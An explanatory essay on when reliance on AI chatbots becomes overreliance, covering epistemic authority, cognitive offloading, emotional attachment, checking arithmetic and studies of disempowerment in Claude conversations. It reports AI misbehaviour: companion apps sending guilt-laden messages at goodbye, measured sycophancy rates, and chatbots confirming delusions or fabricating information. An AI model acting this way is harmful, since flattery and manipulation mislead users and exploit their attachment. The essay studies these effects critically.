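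These numbers are invented, but safeguards prevent only a limited share of errors, so a sufficiently accurate chatbot can make up for lacking them. If it were right 97% of the time with patients who describe their own symptoms, only 3% of them would be left with an uncaught error. The man would then have better reason to follow the chatbot than the doctor, and ignoring it because it is a machine would be underreliance.

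Even if the chatbot is more accurate than the doctor, he has to find out more about it before he can reasonably trust it. He can reasonably trust the doctor without knowing her score, because he knows roughly how people become doctors and what happens to bad ones. To have equally good grounds for trusting the chatbot, he needs to know that somebody competent tested the version he is using on cases like his. If he has never heard of any test and follows the chatbot because it sounds sure, his belief that "the system can do this" may be true, but only by luck.

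### Should a better source replace one's own reasons?

Suppose the chatbot is the better judge, but the man gets dizzy on the stairs and thinks its answer gives this too little weight. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who draws on Joseph Raz's work on authority, argues that an authority's judgment should *pre-empt* his own, meaning that it replaces his reasons for and against the conclusion instead of being weighed with them. Their argument is that if the source has been right more often than he has, letting his own view tip the balance will usually make him less accurate.

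Lange calls the version of this view for machines AI Preemptionism, and rejects it. He argues that familiar objections to pre-emption become stronger when the authority is an AI system:

- A person may assume that a system with a good record has already considered everything they know.
- AI systems can also influence what else the person reads, and they show no hesitation or self-doubt that would warn of a problem.
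- A system may give a verdict without reasons, so that someone who sets aside their own understanding gets nothing in its place.

On the *total evidence* view that Lange prefers, a person treats the system's output as a weighty reason and combines it with their own reasons. They defer to the system by default, but not if the question is outside the area where it has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees, or they know something the system probably did not consider.

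Much depends on how well people can recognise that last case. Suppose that on 100 questions the chatbot would be right 90 times and the man 60 times. If he overrules it on ten questions for no good reason, he can expect 81 + 6 = 87 right answers, which is worse than never overruling it. But if he overrules it only on ten questions where he knows something it doesn't, and on those it would be right four times and he would be right seven times, he gets 86 + 7 = 93. So the track-record argument is right about people who can't tell when they have such knowledge, and Lange is right about people who can. The man has a good reason to doubt the answer if he forgot to mention his dizziness, and much less reason if he did mention it. Even if he forgot, he should probably add the fact and ask again, or see a doctor, before he overrules the chatbot.

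In practice the two views may be close. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower form of pre-emption that lets laypeople disagree with authorities in a limited range of cases. Lange's conditions are also hard for users of a general chatbot to meet, because they will seldom know in which areas anyone has shown it to be reliable.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. Some think an authority must have beliefs and be able to explain its judgments, while others require only that it be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, which Lange thinks is true of some AI systems. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise and that high accuracy alone obliges people to rely on them. They grant AI systems, including language models, only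 weak authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics (IBME).

Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that language models cannot be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. That condition would rule out even a chatbot that never made a mistake, so it does not show that a patient would do badly to follow a chatbot's advice. But he does give up an adviser who has to answer for her mistakes.

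### Do people check human experts any better?

All this may overstate how much thought patients give the matter. They may follow a confident doctor just as uncritically as a confident chatbot. Lack and colleagues cite research in which people judging witnesses relied on how confident the witness seemed, even when the testimony contained contradictions. They also report that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to the source, but few patients ask to see the trial behind a prescription either.

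Human experts are not always a safe choice either. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. His earlier work made the stronger claim that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. His case against AI authority therefore doesn't support trusting human experts instead.

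Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would follow AI advice against their own information. *Protecting Human Cognition in the Age of AI* (Singh, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants over-relied on the advice even when it contradicted their own reasoning or the available context, and that merely knowing it came from an AI could be enough to cause this. If so, participants trusted the advice more than its content justified. Yazan and colleagues add that following the advice could harm both the participants and other people.

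Later findings are mixed. A student thesis that used a simplified online version of the experiment found no significant difference in how often people took advice from ChatGPT and from another participant, with or without time pressure. The design changes may explain the different result, and another participant is not a doctor, but the finding leaves some doubt about whether people are especially inclined to follow AI advice. Yazan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, in which people with an AI system could also search the web. Searching made them less likely to agree blindly, but they were still less accurate than people who had no AI. In Yazan and colleagues' study, some participants relied on the chatbot too little, checking every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for it.

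It is unfair to blame chatbot users for not checking their source when patients don't check their doctors either. But relying on a doctor is still better grounded, because patients benefit from checks they never think about. Licensing boards and colleagues may catch a bad doctor whom none of her patients suspected, while chatbot users often have to find out for themselves whether anyone has tested the chatbot on questions like theirs.

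## Compare the case with tools, habits and emotional attachment

People rely on calculators, notebooks and satellite navigation every day, and are mostly right to, even though these tools have no licence to lose and no colleagues to correct them. A driver who hasn't opened a map in years can follow her satnav to an unfamiliar town without any false belief about it or herself. Whether the same is true of a chatbot user depends on what justifies her reliance.

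### What makes relying on a tool sound

Psychologists call this kind of behaviour *cognitive offloading*. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that reduces mental effort by changing what a task requires someone to process. People do it when they tilt their heads to look at a rotated picture or set a phone to remind them of an appointment. In the computer game Tetris, players must fit falling shapes into gaps. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, cite research by Kirsh and Maglio in which rotating a shape with a button took about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally took about 1,000. Players often pressed the button to find out whether a shape would fit, so pressing it replaced some of their mental work.

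The analyst is also offloading, by Risko and Gilbert's definition, when she pastes a contract into a chatbot and forwards the reply unread, because a few keystrokes spare her an hour of reading. Shaw and Nave use the word only when the user stays in charge of the task, and that narrower sense is more useful for identifying overreliance. The wider sense helps explain why people seek help at all. Risko said in a 2016 press release, reposted by Technology Networks, that similar principles apply to pen and paper, GPS and smartphones. He added that there was little research yet on the long-term effects on people's thinking.

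Suppose the analyst uses a calculator to work out a termination fee of 19% on £48,600. The calculator only does arithmetic, and she knows what can go wrong, such as a mistyped figure or a dead battery. If she leaves a nought off the £48,600, she gets £923.40 instead of £9,234, but she will probably notice because a fifth of nearly £50,000 is close to £10,000. She also decided for herself that she needed to know the fee. Her reliance is sound because the tool has a limited function and known failures, its errors are usually easy to notice, and she sets the goal herself.

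Satellite navigation has the same features to a lesser degree. It finds routes on a stored map, and most drivers know that the map may be out of date. The driver chooses the destination herself, and if the system directs her down a closed road, she sees the barrier. But a tool's narrow function gives little protection if nobody notices its errors. The navigation system on the Royal Majesty was also narrow, and the ship ran aground because its crew didn't notice that the system had malfunctioned.

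A general-purpose chatbot has no bounded function and will answer questions about contracts, rashes and divorce. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this versatility can make a model seem competent at everything and hide its limits in particular areas. The analyst can't list the ways it fails as she can for a calculator, and a wrong paragraph usually reads as well as a right one. She may keep control of the goal, but if she asks "what should we do about this supplier?", she hands over part of the decision about what matters to the company.

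Ibrahim and colleagues also consider why few people worry about losing mental arithmetic to calculators. The tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models are not yet reliable in all the areas where people use them, and the skills at risk include reasoning and judgment, which people need in order to evaluate the answers. Someone who has forgotten long division can still tell when she needs to divide. Reliability will become less of a concern as models improve, but losing judgment would matter even with a model that is nearly always right, because its user still has to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer.

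Some AI tools are closer to calculators. One example would be a program that only finds and highlights the termination clauses in a contract. Anyone who reads a wrongly highlighted clause can see that it is irrelevant, but a missed clause leaves no visible sign, so the analyst would need to know the miss rate, which the supplier could publish. Even a narrow tool's errors can go unnoticed, as they did by radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment. The analyst can also use a general chatbot as a narrow tool by asking it only which clauses to read and then reading them herself.

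### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers argue that some tools are part of the mind. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up its address on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and does the same. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it too, before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

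They pick out four features that make the notebook such a clear case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- The information is available to him without difficulty.
- He endorses the information automatically when he looks it up.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers call past endorsement "arguable" as a criterion for belief, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, but they say the other features certainly play a crucial role. In 1998 they thought the Internet would probably fail on several counts, unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". Many people with a chatbot on their phone now fit that description.

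Automatic endorsement makes overreliance harder to identify. An analyst who immediately accepts whatever the chatbot replies looks overreliant, but she also resembles Otto more closely than a colleague who stops to check. If the chatbot is part of her mind, her belief that "I can now do this" may be true, because the "I" includes the chatbot.

One reply is that the tool has to be there when she needs it. Clark and Chalmers allow for occasional interruptions, since sleep and drink interrupt the brain's own abilities too, but they require the resource to be generally available. The analyst who agrees to explain the company's rights in a meeting without her chatbot is claiming an ability she won't have there. If she could consult it during every meeting, her claim would be easier to defend. So when she says she can do something, her claim is incomplete unless she specifies whether she means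 with the system or without it.

Another reply appeals to past endorsement. Otto can accept the address without checking it because he already judged it when he wrote it down, whereas the analyst has never judged the answer the chatbot just gave her. On this view, a file of chatbot answers that she checked last year could be part of her mind, but the answer she got this morning could not.

That reply assumes that people can tell which entries they endorsed. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* reports experiments in which researchers inserted information into participants' external memory aids. Participants rarely noticed, and often came to remember the inserted information as if it had been there all along. Otto's past endorsement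 may justify his confidence in his own entries, but he may be just as confident in entries that someone else added.

Endorsing an entry also doesn't make it true. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto who mistakenly wrote that the museum was on 51st Street. They say that he believes it is there, and he walks to the wrong street. So a source can be part of someone's mind and still be wrong, as ordinary memories often are. The conditions for counting an entry as a belief don't include a reliable track record. Whether Otto is *reasonable* to accept his entries automatically is a separate question, and the best evidence that he is reasonable is that they have usually taken him to the right place.

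Keeping those two matters apart removes most of the tension. People automatically accept information from a well-integrated, reliable tool, and also from a source they have misjudged. An observer who sees only the acceptance can't tell which is happening and has to ask what grounds the person has for it. A notebook's past accuracy is good evidence because an entry that was right yesterday will still be right tomorrow, unless someone alters it or the museum moves. A chatbot composes a new answer each time, so its past accuracy supports the next answer only if the questions are alike.

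### Dependence without a false belief

People can depend heavily on a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with its ability or theirs, and the simplest is habit. PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory* describes an experiment in which one group could use Google to answer hard trivia questions and another had to rely on memory. Both groups then answered easier questions and could use Google if they liked. Those who had used it before were more likely to use it again, and 30% of them did not try to answer any of the easy questions from memory. They may have known that they could answer these questions correctly either with Google or without it.

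Habit also differs from attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes another trial, for which the researchers planned separate questionnaires on emotional dependence and problematic use. Compulsive use may also come from the product's design. The 2026 paper cites an audit which found that five of six major companion apps used manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye, and that these messages increased engagement.

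*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on emotional attachment in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned participants to them. They also randomised whether people talked about emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model could access earlier chats.

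On 100-point scales, people who used the warmer versions felt better understood than those who used the colder ones (by 10.34 points) and sadder when the week's conversations ended (by 6.04 points). But they did not find the model more helpful (a difference of 0.22 points, 95% confidence interval −1.85 to 2.29). People found the warmer versions more engaging by 11 points in the first session, but by only 4 in the twentieth. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew over the month while their liking for the model fell. Four weeks with a warmer version had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

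These results are good evidence that people can grow more attached to a system without finding it more useful. However, reliance was also 2.71 points higher with the warmer versions (*p* = .042) on Kirk and colleagues' measure, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. This small increase may or may not have been overreliance, because the reported results don't include whether the advice was right. Participants with warmer versions also became somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, so attachment may come with another kind of false belief.

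Loneliness is also poor evidence that someone is attached to an AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most of them (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, *p* = .03) and met more people in person. Some participants said they had asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. An analyst who asks a chatbot about contracts instead of a colleague may lose some company, even if she feels nothing for the chatbot and is right about how well it reads contracts.

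*Lock-in* is dependence on a supplier or a way of working that would take a lot of time or money to leave. Suppose the analyst's company has built its templates, records and approval steps around one chatbot, and moving to another would take six months. Everyone there may know that a rival reads contracts better. They keep using the old one because switching would take so long, and they could describe its faults accurately.

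People may also knowingly depend on a system for a skill they have given up. A driver who stopped learning routes may have been unwise, but she knows she would be lost without her satnav, so she keeps a charger in the car and a road atlas in the boot. Otto is an extreme case, although he lost his memory through illness rather than choice. Ibrahim and colleagues use *overdependence* for a pattern of substituting AI for one's own judgment and learning, and reserve overreliance for failures of judgment in particular cases. They say the two can reinforce each other but can also arise separately.

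### The accurate-information test

If overreliance rests on a false belief about ability, correcting the belief should reduce it. One way to test this is to give users accurate information about how well they and the system each perform on tasks like theirs, change nothing else, and see whether their behaviour changes. Dependence based on habit, attachment or lock-in need not change, because it does not rest on that belief.

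The analyst's case shows why she needs both kinds of information. Suppose, as before, that she thinks the chatbot gets one contract in 200 wrong and that she would catch nine errors in ten. In fact it gets one in 20 wrong, and she would catch only two errors in ten. Checking costs £40 of her time, and an uncaught error costs the company £5,000. A lawyer would catch nine errors in ten and charges £150 a contract.

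With her false beliefs, she forwards every answer unchecked, and five errors in every 100 contracts go through. Once she learns the chatbot's true error rate but not her own, she values her check at 0.05 × 0.9 × £5,000 = £225. It costs only £40, so she checks the contracts herself and still misses four of the five errors. When she also learns how few errors she catches, the value of her check drops to 0.05 × 0.2 × £5,000 = £50, only £10 more than it costs. The lawyer's check is worth £225 and costs £150, a gain of £75, so she sends the contracts to the lawyer, and on average half an error per 100 contracts goes through.

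Suppose a man who talks to a companion app every evening receives equally accurate information. He may learn that its advice is no better than a magazine's and keep talking to it, because he never used it for advice. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users who know that a chatbot is a program and still attribute intentions to it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions that users of a companion app called Soulmate described its closure as losing a relationship. Some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, which a report on the app's accuracy would have done little to relieve.

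The test is a proposal, not an established procedure, and users may fail to change their behaviour for several reasons. They may not believe the information, or may have received too little of it, as perhaps happened with Shaw and Nave's participants, who got feedback on only seven questions. Anyone running the test should therefore ask users to estimate the two error rates again afterwards. If their estimates are now accurate but their behaviour is the same, a false belief about those rates probably isn't sustaining the behaviour. The careless analyst who forwards an answer at ten to six would show this pattern.

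A positive result can also mislead. People may check more just because someone has drawn their attention to mistakes, so a comparison group should receive a message of similar length and seriousness without the information about ability. Accurate information can also affect the other kinds of dependence. A company that learns how bad its chatbot is may decide that giving it up is worth six months of disruption. The test works best when the change in behaviour matches the information, as when the analyst starts sending out the contracts that the chatbot reads badly and keeps using it for the rest.

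| Dependence | What it rests on | What would end it | How it can combine with overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False transfer | A false belief about what the system or the user can do | Accurate information that the user believes and can act on | This is the kind of overreliance in question. It may harden into habit or cost the user a skill. |
| Habit or compulsion | A routine or an urge to use the system | A changed routine or fewer prompts, and perhaps treatment if the use is compulsive | The user asks before thinking, so she never finds out what she could do alone. |
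| Emotional attachment | Comfort, affection or a wish for company | Other company, a fading bond, or loss of access, which may be painful | The user accepts advice because it comes from something that feels like a friend. |
| Lock-in | The cost of changing supplier or workflow | A workable alternative and records that the company can move | Managers who can't leave persuade themselves that the system is good enough. |
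| Known loss of a skill | A true belief that the user can't do the task alone | Retraining, or a backup that does not need the system | The user thinks she could relearn the skill in a day, and her belief stops being true. |

### Is emotional reliance a separate case?

Some would not give emotional attachment its own row. Ibrahim and colleagues say that people may also overrely on language models for emotional support, relationship advice or companionship. Yet they contrast "task-based overreliance" with emotional overdependence, in which users form inappropriate attachments, so the boundary is not sharp even in their account.

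Nguyen and colleagues explain why the line between emotional reliance and overreliance is hard to draw. When people use AI for tasks, reliance becomes overreliance if they accept output that is wrong or harmful. Comfort has no comparable threshold, and setting one by intensity would mean deciding how much emotional support from an AI is too much. The researchers therefore call emotional reliance overreliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. In 114 conversations that 110 adults had with the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, they found at least one behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance in 63.2% and visible signs of harm in 10.5%. The transcripts would not show harm that nobody mentioned, but the gap between the two figures is wide enough that such behaviour alone is weak evidence of harm.

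There is a case for the broader definition. A woman who believes that her companion app cares about her may be wrong about what it can do, much as the analyst is wrong about contracts, and she might stop using it if she changed her mind. But the broader definition covers people who need quite different help. Nguyen and colleagues' examples include difficulty disengaging, which is closer to compulsion, and deferring important judgments to the system, which may well involve a false belief about its ability.

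A person can be both emotionally attached to an AI and overreliant on it. A man who talks to a companion app every evening may feel low when it is offline, which is attachment. If he also asks it whether to leave his job and treats its answer as final because "it knows me better than anyone", he is relying on an ability it may not have. Accurate information about the app's abilities might persuade him to discuss the job with someone else, but he might still tell the app about it that evening.

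## Decide what appropriate use would look like for the task

A man who asks his companion app whether to leave his job may be relying on it too much, but we can't judge that without knowing roughly how much reliance would be appropriate. A short calculation gives a fairly good estimate for tasks with correct answers, but job decisions and wedding speeches need a different standard.

### Whether to use it and whether to check it

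People easily confuse deciding whether to give an AI a task with deciding whether to check its output. For example, a bookkeeper who has to determine whether an unusual invoice is exempt from sales tax can work it out herself or ask a chatbot. If she asks the chatbot, she can then decide whether to look up the rule.

For the checking decision she can use the same rule as the analyst with her contracts. It is handier here to let *p* stand for the chatbot's accuracy on this kind of task instead of its chance of being wrong. She should check when

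(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose she catches and corrects 60% of errors (*d*), an error costs $500 in penalties (*L*) and a check costs $10 of her time (*c*). If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $500 = $15, so she should check. If it is right 98% of the time, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6, so she should skip it. The break-even accuracy is about 96.7%, but she would hardly notice the difference between 95% and 98% from one week to the next.

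If *d* falls to 0.1, perhaps because she looks things up in a guide that doesn't cover unusual invoices, a check with the 95% chatbot is worth only 0.05 × 0.1 × $500 = $2.50, and she shouldn't bother. She also shouldn't bother if the chatbot is right 99.8% of the time and she can still catch six errors in ten, because a check is then worth 60 cents. Checking the 99.8% chatbot wastes her time because there is almost nothing to find, while checking the 95% one does so because she would miss most of its errors. If she doesn't check, errors cost her an average of $25 per invoice with the 95% chatbot and $1 with the 99.8% one.

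Whether she should use the chatbot at all depends on her alternatives. Suppose that working out an invoice herself takes $30 of her time and she gets 97% of them right, while the chatbot is right 95% of the time and costs nothing to ask. Here is her average cost per invoice, counting her time and the expected loss from the remaining errors.

| What she does | If an error costs $500 | If an error costs $5,000 |
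|---|---|---|
| Works it out herself | $45 | $180 |
| Uses the chatbot's answer unchecked | $25 | $250 |
| Checks the answer, catching six errors in ten | $20 | $110 |
| Checks the answer, catching one error in ten | $32.50 | $235 |

With $500 at stake, the chatbot is worth using even if she is bad at checking, in which case she should accept its answers unchecked and expect one in 20 to be wrong. With $5,000 at stake and the same weak check, she should do the work herself. She can't tell this from the checking rule, which only covers whether to check once she has decided to use the chatbot. By that rule she should check, because even the weak check is worth $25 and costs $10, but using the chatbot and checking still costs more than doing the work herself. Whether she should use the AI at all can therefore depend on her skill at checking, which she may well overestimate.

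The rule also leaves out the harm checking can do, since she will sometimes "correct" an answer that was right. If she wrongly overturns 2% of the right answers, she loses an average of 0.95 × 0.02 × $500 = $9.50 per invoice, which reduces the value of her check from $15 to $5.50. The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide when a single error could bankrupt the business.

Some researchers wouldn't call unchecked acceptance appropriate even when it is the cheapest course. Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. They regard accepting everything from a highly accurate system as mere compliance, even if the person does well. Their definition suits a researcher who wants to measure how well people tell good advice from bad, but it seems too strict for the bookkeeper with $500 at stake,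 who can't pick out the wrong answers and would only lose money by trying. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise suggest that heavy reliance with little verification may be a sign of overreliance even when the usual measures look fine. They may be right, but it may also be a sign that the person has calculated that checking would cost more than it saves, which is a sound reason not to check if she has good grounds for her figures.

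### How a user could know the AI's accuracy

She probably knows what an hour of her time costs and can make a fair guess at the penalties, but she is much less likely to know *p*, the chatbot's error rate. The most direct way to estimate it is to try the chatbot on old invoices that an accountant has already settled. If it gets 50 out of 50 right, its true error rate could still be nearly 6% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Checking pays for itself at any rate above 3.3%, and she would need about 90 right answers in a row to rule out a rate that high. She can estimate *d* from the same invoices if a colleague slips in some wrong answers and counts how many she catches.

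If she has no such records, she could check every answer for a few months and count the errors she finds, but she has to allow for the ones she misses. If she catches six in ten, finding three errors in 100 answers suggests that there were five. If she ignored the missed errors, she would put the chatbot's accuracy at 97% and the value of a check at $9, and she would stop checking when she should continue.

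A general benchmark score is easier to find but much less useful to the bookkeeper. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what 85% accuracy on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, means to an everyday user, and they call for simpler summaries of how a model is likely to perform. But even a clear summary would usually be an average. For example, a chatbot might get 99% of routine sales-tax questions right and 75% of unusual ones. On a test with five routine questions for every unusual one, it would score 95%. The bookkeeper asks only about unusual invoices, because she already knows what to do with the rest, so for her *p* is 0.75 and a check is worth $75.

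Measurements of real use show similar unevenness. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, drew on a random sample of 1 million conversations. In roughly 6% of them, people wanted guidance on what to do next as well as information. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy, based on criteria such as whether Claude pushed back and kept its praise in proportion. Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), puts the rate of sycophantic behaviour at 9% overall, but at 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Someone who asked about their marriage and relied on the overall figure would underestimate the risk of sycophancy nearly threefold.

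### Will overreliance fade as AI improves?

If *p* keeps rising, this arithmetic may seem only temporarily relevant, since a chatbot that is almost never wrong can't often lead people to accept wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the traditional kind of overreliance would become rarer. But they argue that the remaining errors are harder to detect, because a more capable system's output is more convincing, and that law and society will still require people to oversee it. Although they do not test this argument, it is plausible. There may also be a further reason for it, since someone who finds one mistake in a hundred answers gets little practice at finding them.

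The reply shows that checking will get worse as errors get harder to catch, but more errors won't necessarily get through. The share of answers that are wrong and go uncaught is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*). For the bookkeeper with the 95% chatbot and the better check, that is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. If the chatbot's successor is right 99% of the time and she catches only one error in ten, the share falls to 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9%. Any chatbot that is right more than 98% of the time would leave her with fewer uncaught errors than she has now, even if she caught none of them.

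How people respond to a better system matters more. If the bookkeeper used the old chatbot for 100 invoices a year and uses the new one for 1,000, she goes from two uncaught errors to nine. The change could still be worthwhile, given how much more work she gets done. It is less worthwhile if she also starts asking about transactions where an error costs $5,000, and even less so if she tells her clients that she catches most of the mistakes, which was true with the old chatbot but isn't with the new one.

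Evidence so far is limited. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. They counted cases where people relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The number of these cases rose between 2015 and 2025, and they remained a sustained share of all incidents even as AI improved a great deal. These results don't support the idea that overreliance was already declining. They are also weak evidence that it was growing, because many more people used AI by the end of the decade and the count covers far more than language models.

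Sycophancy seems to be getting rarer. In a summary of other research on Claude, Anthropic reports that the rate has declined from one generation of models to the next, though no generation has been free of it. Given the 25% figure for relationships, a user would be rash to assume that the rate is now low for the subject they are asking about.

### Judging advice by how things turn out

The checking rule works only if an answer can be wrong. A user deciding whether to take a job can apply it to factual questions, such as what the job pays and whether the company made a profit last year. The rule doesn't help her decide whether the salary is worth moving away from her friends, because accuracy can't be measured for that question.

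For such tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes instead of outputs. By their definition, someone who relies on the model does so appropriately if they achieve the outcome they wanted, and overrelies if they don't. Someone underrelies if they don't use the model and miss an outcome they would have achieved only by using it. The outcome can be a satisfactory piece of writing or a person's well-being. It has to be measured at the right time, which may be immediately for a factual question but days or weeks later for advice.

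This proposal doesn't require a set of correct answers, and it can reveal a problem that reading the output would not. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues that, according to its title, found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but their well-being doesn't improve. Someone checking that advice line by line might have found nothing wrong with it.

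The proposal gives strange results in single cases, as it did with the misread contract. Ana asks a chatbot for the arguments for and against a job, talks to two people who used to work at the company, thinks about it for a week and accepts. Three months later the company collapses because its finance director had been hiding losses. Tom asks the same chatbot whether to take a job, gets a yes, accepts within the minute and loves the job. By the outcome standard, Ana overrelied and Tom relied appropriately, yet hardly anyone would advise a friend to decide the way Tom did.

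Luck matters less in large groups. Suppose researchers had 1,000 people decide in Ana's way and 1,000 similar people decide in Tom's, and a year later 700 of the first group were satisfied, compared with 550 of the second. That would be good evidence that Ana's way of using a chatbot leaves more people satisfied, whatever happened to Ana and Tom themselves. So outcomes are more useful for comparing habits of use than for judging one decision.

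Under this definition, a person also underrelies only if relying would have helped, but overrelies whenever they rely and fail. A patient with an incurable illness who follows a chatbot's sound advice and isn't cured has therefore overrelied, though no other adviser could have cured him. It would be fairer to count overreliance only when the person would have done better without the AI or by using it differently. It is harder to decide when to judge the outcome. A few weeks is too soon to judge a new career chosen on a chatbot's advice, and after ten years so much else has happened that the chatbot's part may be impossible to trace.

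### Judging it by what the user would endorse

Another standard is whether the user would endorse how they used the AI if they understood its part in the result and had time to think. Ana would probably stand by her week of thinking even after the company collapsed. Tom might feel uneasy once he realised that he would have accepted a no just as quickly. The standard also allows delegation, since a woman who hates planning may still be glad, when she thinks about it later, that she let a chatbot choose her holiday.

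Judging AI use by its outcome works well for writing if the outcome includes everything the writer wanted. Suppose a man gives a eulogy that a chatbot wrote. Everyone at the funeral admires it, but he comes home feeling that he used a stranger's words about his own father. The eulogy was a success unless he also wanted to speak for himself, and he may not have known that he wanted to until afterwards.

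Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, use a related idea. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that:

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgments are not authentic to their own values;
- their actions don't fit those values.

They use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead him to believe the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure him into putting economic needs above wildlife when he doesn't rank them that way himself. Or he might be clear about both the facts and his values but, because he is short of time, submit an AI-drafted public comment that fails to express his position.

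On this account, deference and the loss of a skill don't count as disempowerment unless they affect one of those three things. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The definition is broader than reflective endorsement in one respect, because a person with false beliefs can sincerely endorse everything he does and still be disempowered.

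Asking people what they endorse is a flawed test because the AI may have changed the judgment they answer with. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with an opinionated language model, and the opinions they expressed shifted. Suppose a month of conversations with an AI convinces Tom that money matters more to him than he had thought. He will then endorse his choice of a well-paid job, but his endorsement is partly a product of the conversations it is meant to assess. Good advice also changes people's minds, though, and treating every such change as suspect would rule out learning from any adviser.

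Tom can write down what matters to him before he asks, so he can see later whether his priorities have moved. He can also start a fresh conversation and say he is leaning the other way. If the chatbot supported him when he wanted the job and also supports him when he says he doesn't, its support was no reason to change his mind. Neither precaution will show him whether his new priorities are better than his old ones.

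### What conversation logs show

Most discussion of these effects has been theoretical or has relied on small numbers of people. Sharma and colleagues looked for them in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of disempowerment potential. The researchers measured potential rather than actual disempowerment because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a person valued or did next.

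The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms delusional beliefs or gives fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
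| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

These figures do not measure how common overreliance is. The rating for reality distortion depends largely on what Claude wrote, so a conversation can be rated severe even if the user closed the window and forgot about it. Users who hand over many decisions may also be happy with the arrangement, with good reason.

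The rate varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (the chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%). The figure was roughly 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Potential was also more common when users treated Claude as an authority, were attached to it, depended on it day to day or were in a vulnerable state. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

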